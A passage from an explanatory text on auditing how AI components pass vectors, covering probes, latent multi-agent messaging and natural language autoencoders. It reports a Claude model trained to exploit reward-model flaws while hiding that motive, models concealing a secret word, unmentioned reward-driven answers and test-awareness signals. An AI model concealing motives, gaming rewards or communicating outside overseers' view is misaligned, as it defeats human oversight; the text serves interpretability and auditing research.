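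A factory monitor built this way could have the same weakness. If a bearing overheats without warning for eleven minutes and the top level takes one state per hour, the event may fall between two states. Even if it doesn't, training does little to make the encoder record events that its level can't predict. A text summarizer might also drop the event, but its developers can instruct it in words to report overheating.

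### The fast and slow states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released in 2025, solves grid puzzles without writing out any reasoning. It has 27 million parameters, tiny for a modern model. Its two levels communicate only through vectors, and researchers have tested in detail what each level does. HRM doesn't summarize, though, because both levels hold vectors of the same size.

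The lower level keeps a fast state *z*<sub>L</sub> and the upper level a slow state *z*<sub>H</sub>. Each holds 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. With *x* as the encoded puzzle, the updates are

fast: *z*<sub>L</sub> ← *f*<sub>L</sub>(*z*<sub>L</sub>, *z*<sub>H</sub> + *x*)

slow: *z*<sub>H</sub> ← *f*<sub>H</sub>(*z*<sub>H</sub>, *z*<sub>L</sub>)

where *f*<sub>L</sub> and *f*<sub>H</sub> are neural networks. The model updates the fast state twice, then the slow state once, and does all of this twice per step. After up to 16 steps, an output layer converts the slow state into an answer.

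A natural guess is that the slow state holds the plan and the fast state works out the details. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Rodrigues and Kang tested what each state does by interfering with it while the model worked on very hard Sudokus and 30-by-30 mazes. In some runs they set a state to zero at every step, and in others they replaced it at one step with the state from a different puzzle. The table gives the change in percentage points.

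| Intervention | Sudoku: correct cells | Mazes: valid paths |
|---|---|---|
| Slow state set to zero throughout | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| Fast state set to zero throughout | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| Slow state from another puzzle, step 4 | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| Fast state from another puzzle, step 4 | −2.3 | −43.2 |

In Sudoku, the slow state holds the developing solution. When the researchers inserted the slow state from another puzzle, the answer shifted toward that puzzle's solution and even overwrote some of the given digits. Swapping the fast state made almost no difference. In mazes, the fast state carried the path for most of the run, and the slow state mattered little until the last step, when it became important because the output layer reads only that state.

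So an auditor who had worked out the two roles on Sudoku would have looked for the path in the wrong state. The choice of measure also matters. Setting either state to zero changed the share of correct maze cells by less than one percentage point, because most cells are walls and open floor that the model only has to copy. The damage appeared only when the researchers checked whether the path was valid.

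The hierarchy may not be what makes HRM good at Sudoku. A model of the same size that repeatedly updated a single state solved 51.4% of the test puzzles, slightly more than HRM. That was its best result from several points in training, and the others ranged from 25% to 34%, so it is roughly equal to HRM at best. A similar model that processed each puzzle only once solved almost none, so the repetition clearly helped.

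Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as gradually refining its solution, which is true on average. Earlier in 2026, in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu tracked individual puzzles and found that the error usually fell quickly at first, stayed level for many steps, and then either dropped suddenly to zero or never did. Because the sudden drops happen at different times, the average over many puzzles looks like a smooth decline.

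Ren and Liu also found that HRM sometimes failed on Sudokus with only one empty cell, and that on very easy puzzles it often found the right answer and then changed it. They concluded that the model guesses a stable state and can get stuck in a wrong one. They raised its accuracy on hard Sudokus from 55.0% to 96.9% by giving it more and better chances to guess, using changes to the training data, varied versions of each puzzle and several copies of the model.

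People may be able to catch some of such a model's errors without reading its vectors, by checking whether its slow state settles. In the later study, the slow state settled on the Sudokus that HRM solved and kept moving on those it failed, so a state that keeps moving is a useful warning. But in some of the failures that Ren and Liu found, the model had settled just as firmly on a wrong answer, so a stable state doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

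### Facts that a probe can find and the model may not use

Rodrigues and Kang trained probes to recover facts about each puzzle from HRM's states. By the last step, probes could detect with about 88% accuracy whether a digit broke the Sudoku rules for its row, column or box. For mazes, probes detected whether the model's path was valid, with 95.7% accuracy from the slow state and 92.1% from the fast state.

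Some of these probes were only about as accurate as always giving the most common answer. HRM's path was valid in about 92% of the test mazes, so always answering "valid" would have been right about as often as the probe on the fast state. HRM filled in about 82% of Sudoku cells correctly, and a probe for whether a cell was correct reached 82.5% accuracy. Other facts were clearly present. For example, a probe identified the digit in a cell with 98.9% accuracy from ten possible answers.

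The next question was whether HRM used what the probes had found. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

*z* ← *z* − (*z* · *w*)*w*

removes the part of the state *z* that lies along it and leaves the rest unchanged. The probe then gets no information from the state. If HRM relied on the same direction, its answers should get noticeably worse.

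Removing the probes' directions had little effect on either Sudokus or mazes, about the same as removing random directions. The probe results alone would also not have shown which of the maze model's two states carried the path. The probes found information about the path in both states, but swapping the states had shown that the fast one carried it for most of the run.

A probe is a separate model trained to find any pattern in a vector that correlates with a given fact, so it can succeed by using information that the next level ignores. Suppose two entries in a vector both record whether the coolant flow dropped, and the next level reads only the second. A probe might learn to read the first. It would be right every time, but erasing that entry would not change the next level's output.

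However, erasing the first entry would also change nothing if the next level read both entries and needed only one of them. So the experiment shows that the particular directions the probes found are not especially important, but it doesn't prove that HRM ignores these facts. HRM may store the same fact in many places, and it can rebuild some of what it loses because it receives the puzzle again at every fast update. When probes were trained five times to detect whether a maze cell was near the goal, they reached about 85% accuracy with directions that had almost nothing in common from one run to the next. The probes, at least, could read the same fact in many ways.

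The researchers also tried a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a vector down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku model's score by 3.6 percentage points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. None of the features corresponded to a single rule of Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread widely across the states. But they examined only one small model, and another way of ranking or defining the features might find a smaller set that matters.

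The object-counting image models described earlier showed the same gap between what a probe can find and what affects the answer. For an auditor, a successful probe is a reason to test further. Swapping in a state from another puzzle gives stronger evidence, because the answer changes in a way the researcher can predict. But the swap shows only that something in the whole state matters, and the state for one Sudoku contains more than 40,000 numbers.

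### Why agents might send vectors

Language-model agents normally send each other text. The sender reduces its internal state to one token at a time, and the receiver has to process those tokens from the beginning. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey by Liu, argues for vectors on the grounds that a token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a vector inside a large model has room for more than 40,000. A vector can also preserve information that is lost when the model chooses a single token, such as the alternatives it considered and how likely each one was.

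This comparison overstates the advantage of vectors. A message can have many tokens, and about 2,500 of them could carry 40,000 bits. Also, 40,000 bits is the vector's storage capacity, and much of it may go to decimal places that make no difference to the receiver.

A prominent example is LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). In one version, four copies of the same language model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. In another, specialists in mathematics, science and code pass their work to a summarizer. Every agent except the last works without generating any words. The model takes the vector from its final layer, adjusts it with a fixed formula, and feeds it back in as the next input, typically a few dozen times.

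The agent then hands over its *KV cache*, the vectors called keys and values that a language model stores in each of its layers for every token it has processed. These vectors let the model use earlier material without processing it again. The next agent places the sender's cache in front of its own and continues as if it had processed that material itself, and only the last agent writes text.

Zou and colleagues estimate that reasoning in vectors could be 236 to 471 times as efficient as reasoning in text, depending on the size of the model. This theoretical figure grows with the length of the vector and rests on an assumption about how vectors represent ideas. The measured improvements over single agents and agents that exchange text were smaller but still substantial. Accuracy was up to 14.6% higher, the system produced 71 to 84% fewer output tokens, and answers came about four times as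 fast.

*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (October 2026) describes another team of four agents in which only the solver writes text. Each agent adds its own cache to everything it received, so the unreadable part of the record grows at every level.

When agents exchange text, their messages give people a record to check, but LatentMAS leaves no such record of the steps before the answer. Liu therefore recommends text wherever people need to oversee the system. Elsewhere, the survey suggests sending a short readable statement alongside the detailed vectors. The statement helps only if it matches the vectors, and Liu cites a test in which a check of the visible text alone missed tampering with the cache.

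### Testing vector messages by swapping them

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender worked out. The extra vectors might simply change how the receiver behaves, whatever they contain. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu, in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested LatentMAS by replacing the message just before it reached the agent that writes the answer. They kept everything else about the receiver the same and compared four conditions:

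- no message
- a message that the sender produced for a different question from the same test
- a message that the receiver produced for itself, with the same amount of computation
- the real message

The second condition is the most informative. A message about a different question has the same format and about the same length as the real one, but contains nothing specific to the actual question. The overall effect of the real message is therefore the effect of getting a message about another question instead of none, plus the additional effect of getting the right message. The table gives both effects in percentage points of accuracy for two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight language model.

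| Test | Model | Questions | Overall effect | Message about another question | Added by the right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
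| ARC-C | 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

In competition math, more than half of the smaller model's improvement and most of the larger model's remained when the message was about the wrong problem. Someone who looked only at the overall effect would have credited all of the improvement to communication. In the first row, the message's content helped by about five points, but receiving any message hurt by about six, so the same person would have wrongly concluded that the message did nothing.

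Comparing the real message with the self-made one shows whether a second agent was needed. For the smaller model on school math, the receiver did about as well with a message it had produced itself, so the useful content didn't have to come from another agent. For the larger model on competition math, the receiver scored 10 points higher with the real message.

These samples are small, so the estimates are very uncertain. For the smaller model on competition math, the 6.67 points added by the right message could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 12.5. The method of swapping messages is more useful than any single number in the table.

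In August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath reported a similar but larger test in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, with 500 questions per condition and up to five runs. On ordinary tests of math, science and medicine, replacing the correct message with one about another question made little difference to Qwen3's scores. The largest gain from the correct message was 1.5 points, for the smaller model on school math. Zhang and Emu had found a gain of about five points there, so their estimate was probably too high. The larger study did not include competition math, where the receiver fails more often on its own and so has more to gain from help.

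The medical questions also show why the choice of comparison matters. The receiver answered 75.2% correctly with the real message and 74.8% with a message about another question. When Cheng and colleagues instead set every number in the message to zero, accuracy fell by 14.7 points. An auditor who used only the zero test would have concluded that the content was important, but a message of zeros can disrupt the receiver simply because it is unlike anything the receiver normally gets. For the same reason, the swaps in the HRM experiments are better evidence than the tests that set a state to zero.

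### When the receiver needs the message

In all of those tests, the receiver had the question and could often answer it alone. Cheng and colleagues also built a test that the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender saw four random pairs of made-up names and code words. The receiver saw only a code word and had to choose which of four names went with it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

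The test covered LatentMAS and two other systems, KVComm and C2C. KVComm sends the cache from only some of the model's layers, 11 of 36 in this test. C2C uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for a different model. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Message | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right pairs | 100% | 32% | 23% |
| Pairs from another question | 11% | 23% | 23% |
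| Pairs that can't answer the question | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| All zeros | 2% | 24% | 6% |

LatentMAS passed on the information perfectly. When its receiver got pairs from another question, it relied on them and did worse than guessing, with 64% of its answers matching the other question's answer. KVComm passed on a little of the information. C2C passed on none that the test could detect, even though its receiver did much better with a normal message than with zeros. The researchers tested only one version of each system, and the random names may be harder to translate than ordinary language. Still, a system can send a large vector message that affects the receiver without conveying a simple fact.

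A layered summarizer is closer to this test than to the math questions. Its upper level never receives the signals themselves, so it would need any vectors passed up from below, and people couldn't read them. By swapping messages, an auditor could learn whether the upper level depends on them, but not which facts it took from them. Finding that out requires either translating the vectors into words or restricting the level to named concepts from the start.

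## Turning vectors into readable explanations

Developers would normally train a model to translate vectors into words by showing it many vectors paired with correct descriptions, but nobody has those descriptions. Researchers can create correct answers for some questions about the vectors. For example, they can put a known instruction in a prompt and train a second model, an *activation oracle*, to answer questions about that instruction from the first model's activations. But an auditor who uses an oracle has to know what to ask, and the question can give away the expected answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

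Anthropic published that paper in May 2026. Its main method, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), needs no questions or correct descriptions. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In an NLA, the input is an activation and the code is English text.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA involves three copies of the model under study. The *target model* is the copy whose activations researchers want to understand, and it never changes. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. One round trip works like this:

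1. The target model processes a passage, and software records its activation at one token in one layer. In the main tests on Claude models, this layer was two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, which together make up the *explanation*.
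3. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and outputs a vector.
4. The training program compares this vector with the original activation and adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring the two closer together.

If *h* is the activation, *z* the explanation and *AR*(*z*) the reconstructor's output, training reduces the loss

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²

Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

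FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average of all the activations. Suppose that guessing *h̄* every time gives an average error of 0.5, and the NLA's average error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an NLA that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

An untrained verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

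In the main stage, the verbalizer writes new explanations, and reinforcement learning favors those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same explanations. By the end of training, the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated had reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from the warm start's style keep the text in English. The researchers also tested whether the explanations carried information in their wording rather than their meaning. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning.

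The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so translating a whole transcript is impractical if it is longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Anyone who used an NLA to monitor a large system would have to choose which vectors to translate.

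### Rhymes, languages and hidden motives

When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it usually ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this reflected a plan, the researchers edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. With Δ as the difference, they changed the activation at the line break to

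*h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and about half of the attempts produced the intended new rhyme. Some of the others were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This edit might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the system message contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then replaced the reward for even numbers in the explanation with a penalty. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't supply any number. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

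NLAs also helped find a fault in training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case Claude answered in Russian, and the NLA explanations had referred to Russian long before it began to write. The prompt mentioned vodka, but Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

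The most demanding test was an audit of a model with a hidden motive. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study of 52 flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It then taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these flaws and hide this. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate to its recipes. An auditing agent had to discover both the model's strange habits and the reason for them, which was to exploit flaws it had learned about in reward models.

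According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the reason in 12 to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's activations.

The setup also helped the NLA in two ways. Its verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the audited model, so they had been trained on the invented study too. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found signs of the motive. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer included many of the individual habits but not the motive. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. Agents that could search only the early training data often found the invented study almost immediately.

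A different group has since used the same method to find hidden information. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models.

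### Confabulated details

NLA explanations contain a lot of confabulation. The explanation for one text about Korean history correctly identified the Joseon dynasty but referred to a specific historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about people, places or quotations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about other details.

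When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared in several of the explanations were also more likely to be true. They therefore recommend looking for recurring themes and treating any single detail with suspicion. If an NLA translated the vectors in the factory example, repeated references to overheating would be a good reason to check the sensor log, but an exact temperature that appeared once would be very weak evidence.

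This rule helps auditors decide what to check, but it comes from claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text. We don't know whether it also applies to claims about the model's reasoning. An error about the reasoning could recur in every explanation, especially if the verbalizer tends to describe all models the same way.

Smaller open-weight models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Given only the explanation, another model could answer 79 to 86% of questions about properties of the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. Yet the source text contradicted or didn't support 76 to 93% of the explanations' claims. When one of the paper's own NLAs explained a sentence about a singer's real name, it gave three wrong names,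 but a reader could still tell that the sentence was about someone's real name.

It is unclear whether training makes the explanations less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models, unsupported claims increased as the reconstructions improved. Zhang and Turner saw the same trend with Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of correct claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Either way, a rising FVE does not mean that the explanations are becoming more truthful.

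### Identifying a vector without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that reconstruction can't establish faithfulness even in principle. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs enough information to identify it. A text can provide this and still be wrong about what the activation does.

In their example, an explanation claims that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, in which case deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstructed vector. The score does not depend on what the model is actually doing in either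 case.

A small invented code takes this to the extreme. Suppose the lower level of the factory monitor sends one of four vectors about pump 4, all equally common, and an NLA translates them as follows:

| What happened | Vector | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The pump overheated | (1, 0) | "The pump ran normally." |
| The pump ran normally | (0, 1) | "The coolant ran low." |
| The coolant ran low | (−1, 0) | "Someone switched the pump off." |
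| Someone switched the pump off | (0, −1) | "The pump overheated." |

Each vector has its own sentence, so a reconstructor that has learned the table recovers every vector exactly. The loss is zero and the FVE is 1, although every explanation is false. In the terms used earlier, the text is legible and sufficient for recovering the vector, but unfaithful. Paraphrasing would not expose the code, because the reconstructor could still map "The pump worked as usual" to (1, 0).

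Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a thorough scramble, because the warm start uses mostly sensible descriptions. Zhang and Turner instead instructed Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start, then trained the NLA as usual. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but only 0.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA.

The false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and this seems to carry much of the information. An NLA that began with only the final paragraph of each normal description, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

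In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start description with a sentence demanding that Carthage be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of its 780 steps. Explanations had a length limit, and the sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor because it was always the same. Training therefore tends to remove useless text, but it can keep a false statement that helps identify the activation.

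*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found smaller private codes that arose without a false warm start. Dingeto trained NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts he knew completely. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. When he gave the same explanations to a separately trained reconstructor, most of the reliance on false wording disappeared, but the reliance on true claims remained. An auditor could use the same test, since a second reconstructor would not have learned the first pair's private code.

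Dingeto also changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from an NLA that Anthropic had released. Only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction, though the true share is probably higher because the test often missed information that he knew was present. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in each explanation at once, and the FVE fell by 0.22. Replacing the topics and style instead lowered it by only 0.07. Both Dingeto's result and this one could be right if the details overlap, so that changing one makes little difference but changing all of them removes the information they share. About 90% of the details in the LessWrong study were false, so false details can still be useful to a reconstructor.

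### What the edits and audits prove

The best defense of NLAs is the editing experiment rather than the reconstruction score. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and predicted the effect from the ordinary meaning of the words, and they were right about half the time. The invented factory code would fail this test. If an auditor changed "The pump ran normally" to "The coolant ran low", the reconstructor would return (0, 1), and the next level would report a normal pump instead of a coolant problem.

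The discoveries of the faulty training data and the hidden motive are also hard to explain if the text is merely a private code that identifies vectors. Such a code would have given the researchers no reason to look for untranslated answers. The auditing agents could read the text only as ordinary English, and it led them to the motive, which other tools seldom revealed. In these cases at least, the explanations contained true and useful information about the model.

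Šekrst and Geld accept the results of the edits but draw a narrower conclusion. Editing a word can make the reconstructor produce a different activation. The model's behavior can then show that this activation matters, but not that it is, for instance, a *belief* about rewards. It could equally represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency toward certain answers, since either would respond to the same edit.

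The difference matters most when nobody can observe the truth directly. Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. The explanations contained such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found fewer signs when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if an activation only responded to artificial prompts or a benchmark's format. The results show that Claude's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but they are weaker evidence that Claude believes it is being tested.

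A larger study from August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, suggests that NLAs are poor at revealing causes. The researchers collected unexpected behaviors from ordinary use and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called "randomNum", whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

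The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversations and asked it to predict which edits would change the behavior. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle, or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

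The two kinds of test require different information. In the audit, the agent had to find a concept the model was hiding, and a few words about reward models could be enough. Predicting the effect of an edit required knowing what caused a behavior, and the relevant words were usually already in the conversation. This supports using NLAs to suggest what a model may be representing, but not to determine why it acted.

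Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviors they studied were simpler than those in Anthropic's safety audits, where the tools might help more. They still recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only "suggestive evidence". They also suggest that safety reports distinguish between what a reader could learn from the transcript and what only the tool revealed.

Šekrst and Geld propose a similar split within each explanation, with one field for claims that identify an activation and another for claims about its purpose. An auditor could test a claim about purpose by editing it and running both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. If the vector stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the auditor can apply the difference between the two vectors to the model, as in the rhyme experiment, and check whether the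 model's behavior changes as the claim implies.

### Rewarding partial information

One proposed fix, Flow-NLA, changes how training scores the explanations. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues pointed out that the standard loss can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and both the activation and the reconstructor's output must be vectors of length 1. If the reconstructor has no information about the direction and outputs "right", its squared error is 0 when the true direction is right, 4 when it is left, and 2 when it is up or down, for an average of 2.

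Now suppose the explanation correctly states that the direction is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, so the explanation carries one bit of information. But if the reconstructor guesses "right", its error is either 0 or 4 and the average is still 2, so this true but incomplete explanation earns no reward.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a second clue, which is a copy of the activation with random noise added:

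*x* = *a* · *h* + *b* · noise, with *a*² + *b*² = 1

The reconstructor uses the explanation to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies halfway between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" indicates that the original was "right". Training repeats this at many noise levels and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that make the noise easier to remove. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" now earns a reward of about one bit.

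The table compares the standard method with Flow-NLA on three open-weight models. The accuracy column shows how often another model correctly answered questions about the source text using only the explanation.

| Target model | Method | Accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
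| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA produced fewer confabulations with about the same accuracy, but most of its claims were still unsupported. On a separate test of whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did slightly worse for two of the three models. Lek and colleagues used automated judges throughout and caution that other differences between the runs may explain part of the improvement.

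The new reward doesn't depend on whether a claim is true either. The invented factory code would earn the maximum reward, because each of its false sentences still identifies exactly one vector.

The LessWrong post describes a more direct remedy, an added reward for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. The experiment used one model and counted only exact matches. Lek and colleagues warn that training on the source text could lead the verbalizer away from what the activation contains. Such a reward also can't verify claims about the model's reasoning, because the source text doesn't contain them.

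### Training a model to be decodable

Dingeto's proposal from July 2026, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. The developer chooses some facts that the activations should keep in an easily readable form. During training, small linear predictors try to recover these facts from a chosen layer, and their errors count against the model:

total loss = language loss + *w* · predictor loss

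Here the language loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and *w* sets how much weight the predictors get. The predictors resemble probes, which examine a finished model, except that they change the model as it trains. In the factory example, a developer could use them to ensure the vectors from the lower level always show whether the coolant flow dropped.

Dingeto measured the results with new probes not used in training. In his artificial stories and scenes, these probes recovered every chosen fact in all five runs. New NLAs trained on the resulting models described the chosen facts correctly nearly 100% of the time, and no private codes appeared. The language loss hardly changed.

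The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose a set of words and trained the model to keep a readable record of which ones had occurred recently. Of the words the NLA reported for the RECAP model, 44 to 46% had occurred, compared with about 6% for an ordinary version of the model. Probes recovered the information more reliably than the NLA expressed it. Tracking 64 words had no clear downside, but tracking 512 made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

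An auditor can therefore use a probe to check the NLA's claims. Given a random pair of claims, one true and one false, the probe for the RECAP model rated the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model. Dingeto then simulated an attacker who could change the text of the explanations but not the activations. The attacker replaced true words with false ones, choosing those that kept the reconstruction score high. These edits removed about 87% of the score's penalty for false claims. The RECAP probe still distinguished true words from false ones 95% of the time, while the probe for the ordinary model did no better than chance.

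This protection covers only the facts that the developer chose. For other words, the RECAP model was no easier to check than the ordinary one. The chosen facts also became harder to recover within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors, so developers would have to preserve the protection whenever they updated the model.

RECAP also does not guarantee that the model uses the information it stores. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behavior barely changed.

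## Building the middle level from named concepts

Unlike RECAP, a *concept bottleneck* makes the next level rely on concepts that people have chosen, by giving it nothing else. In the arthritis grader described earlier, the first model turns the x-ray *x* into concept scores *c*, and the second predicts the severity *y* from them:

*x* → *c* → *y*

Koh and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, reviving an idea from older systems that recognized faces and animals. If each score means only what its name says, a person can read everything the second model receives, but the scores often contain more information than their names describe.

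### Correcting a score

Yellow-billed and black-billed cuckoos look alike, but the yellow-billed species has a partly yellow bill and more red in its wings. Suppose the second model adds up points for each species:

yellow-billed = 2 × (yellow bill) + (reddish wings)

black-billed = 2 × (1 − yellow bill) + (1 − reddish wings)

The first model scores a photograph taken in the shade at 0.2 for "yellow bill" and 0.6 for "reddish wings". These scores give the yellow-billed cuckoo 1.0 point and the black-billed cuckoo 2.0, so the system chooses the wrong species. A birdwatcher notices that the bill is yellow and changes the "yellow bill" score from 0.2 to 1. The totals become 2.6 and 0.4, and the system now chooses the yellow-billed cuckoo.

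Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing scores with the true values from their datasets. On the knee x-rays, where severity is scored from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped identify birds, but a large improvement took several groups of corrections. The bird results are optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same listed attributes.

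The bottleneck was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the x-rays, where radiologists already use the same ten concepts to grade the disease. It was less accurate at distinguishing 200 bird species by 112 attributes, by an amount that depended on how the researchers trained the two models.

| Training | What the second model learns from | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 24.0% |
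| Sequential | Scores from the finished first model | 24.3% |
| Joint | Scores from the first model while both train | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% |

Joint training minimizes the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. It gave the best bird results of the three methods, but its model responded less well to corrections than the independently trained one. When the researchers set λ very low on the x-rays, supplying the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse, because the second model depended on something in the scores besides the concepts.

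### How a score can hide information

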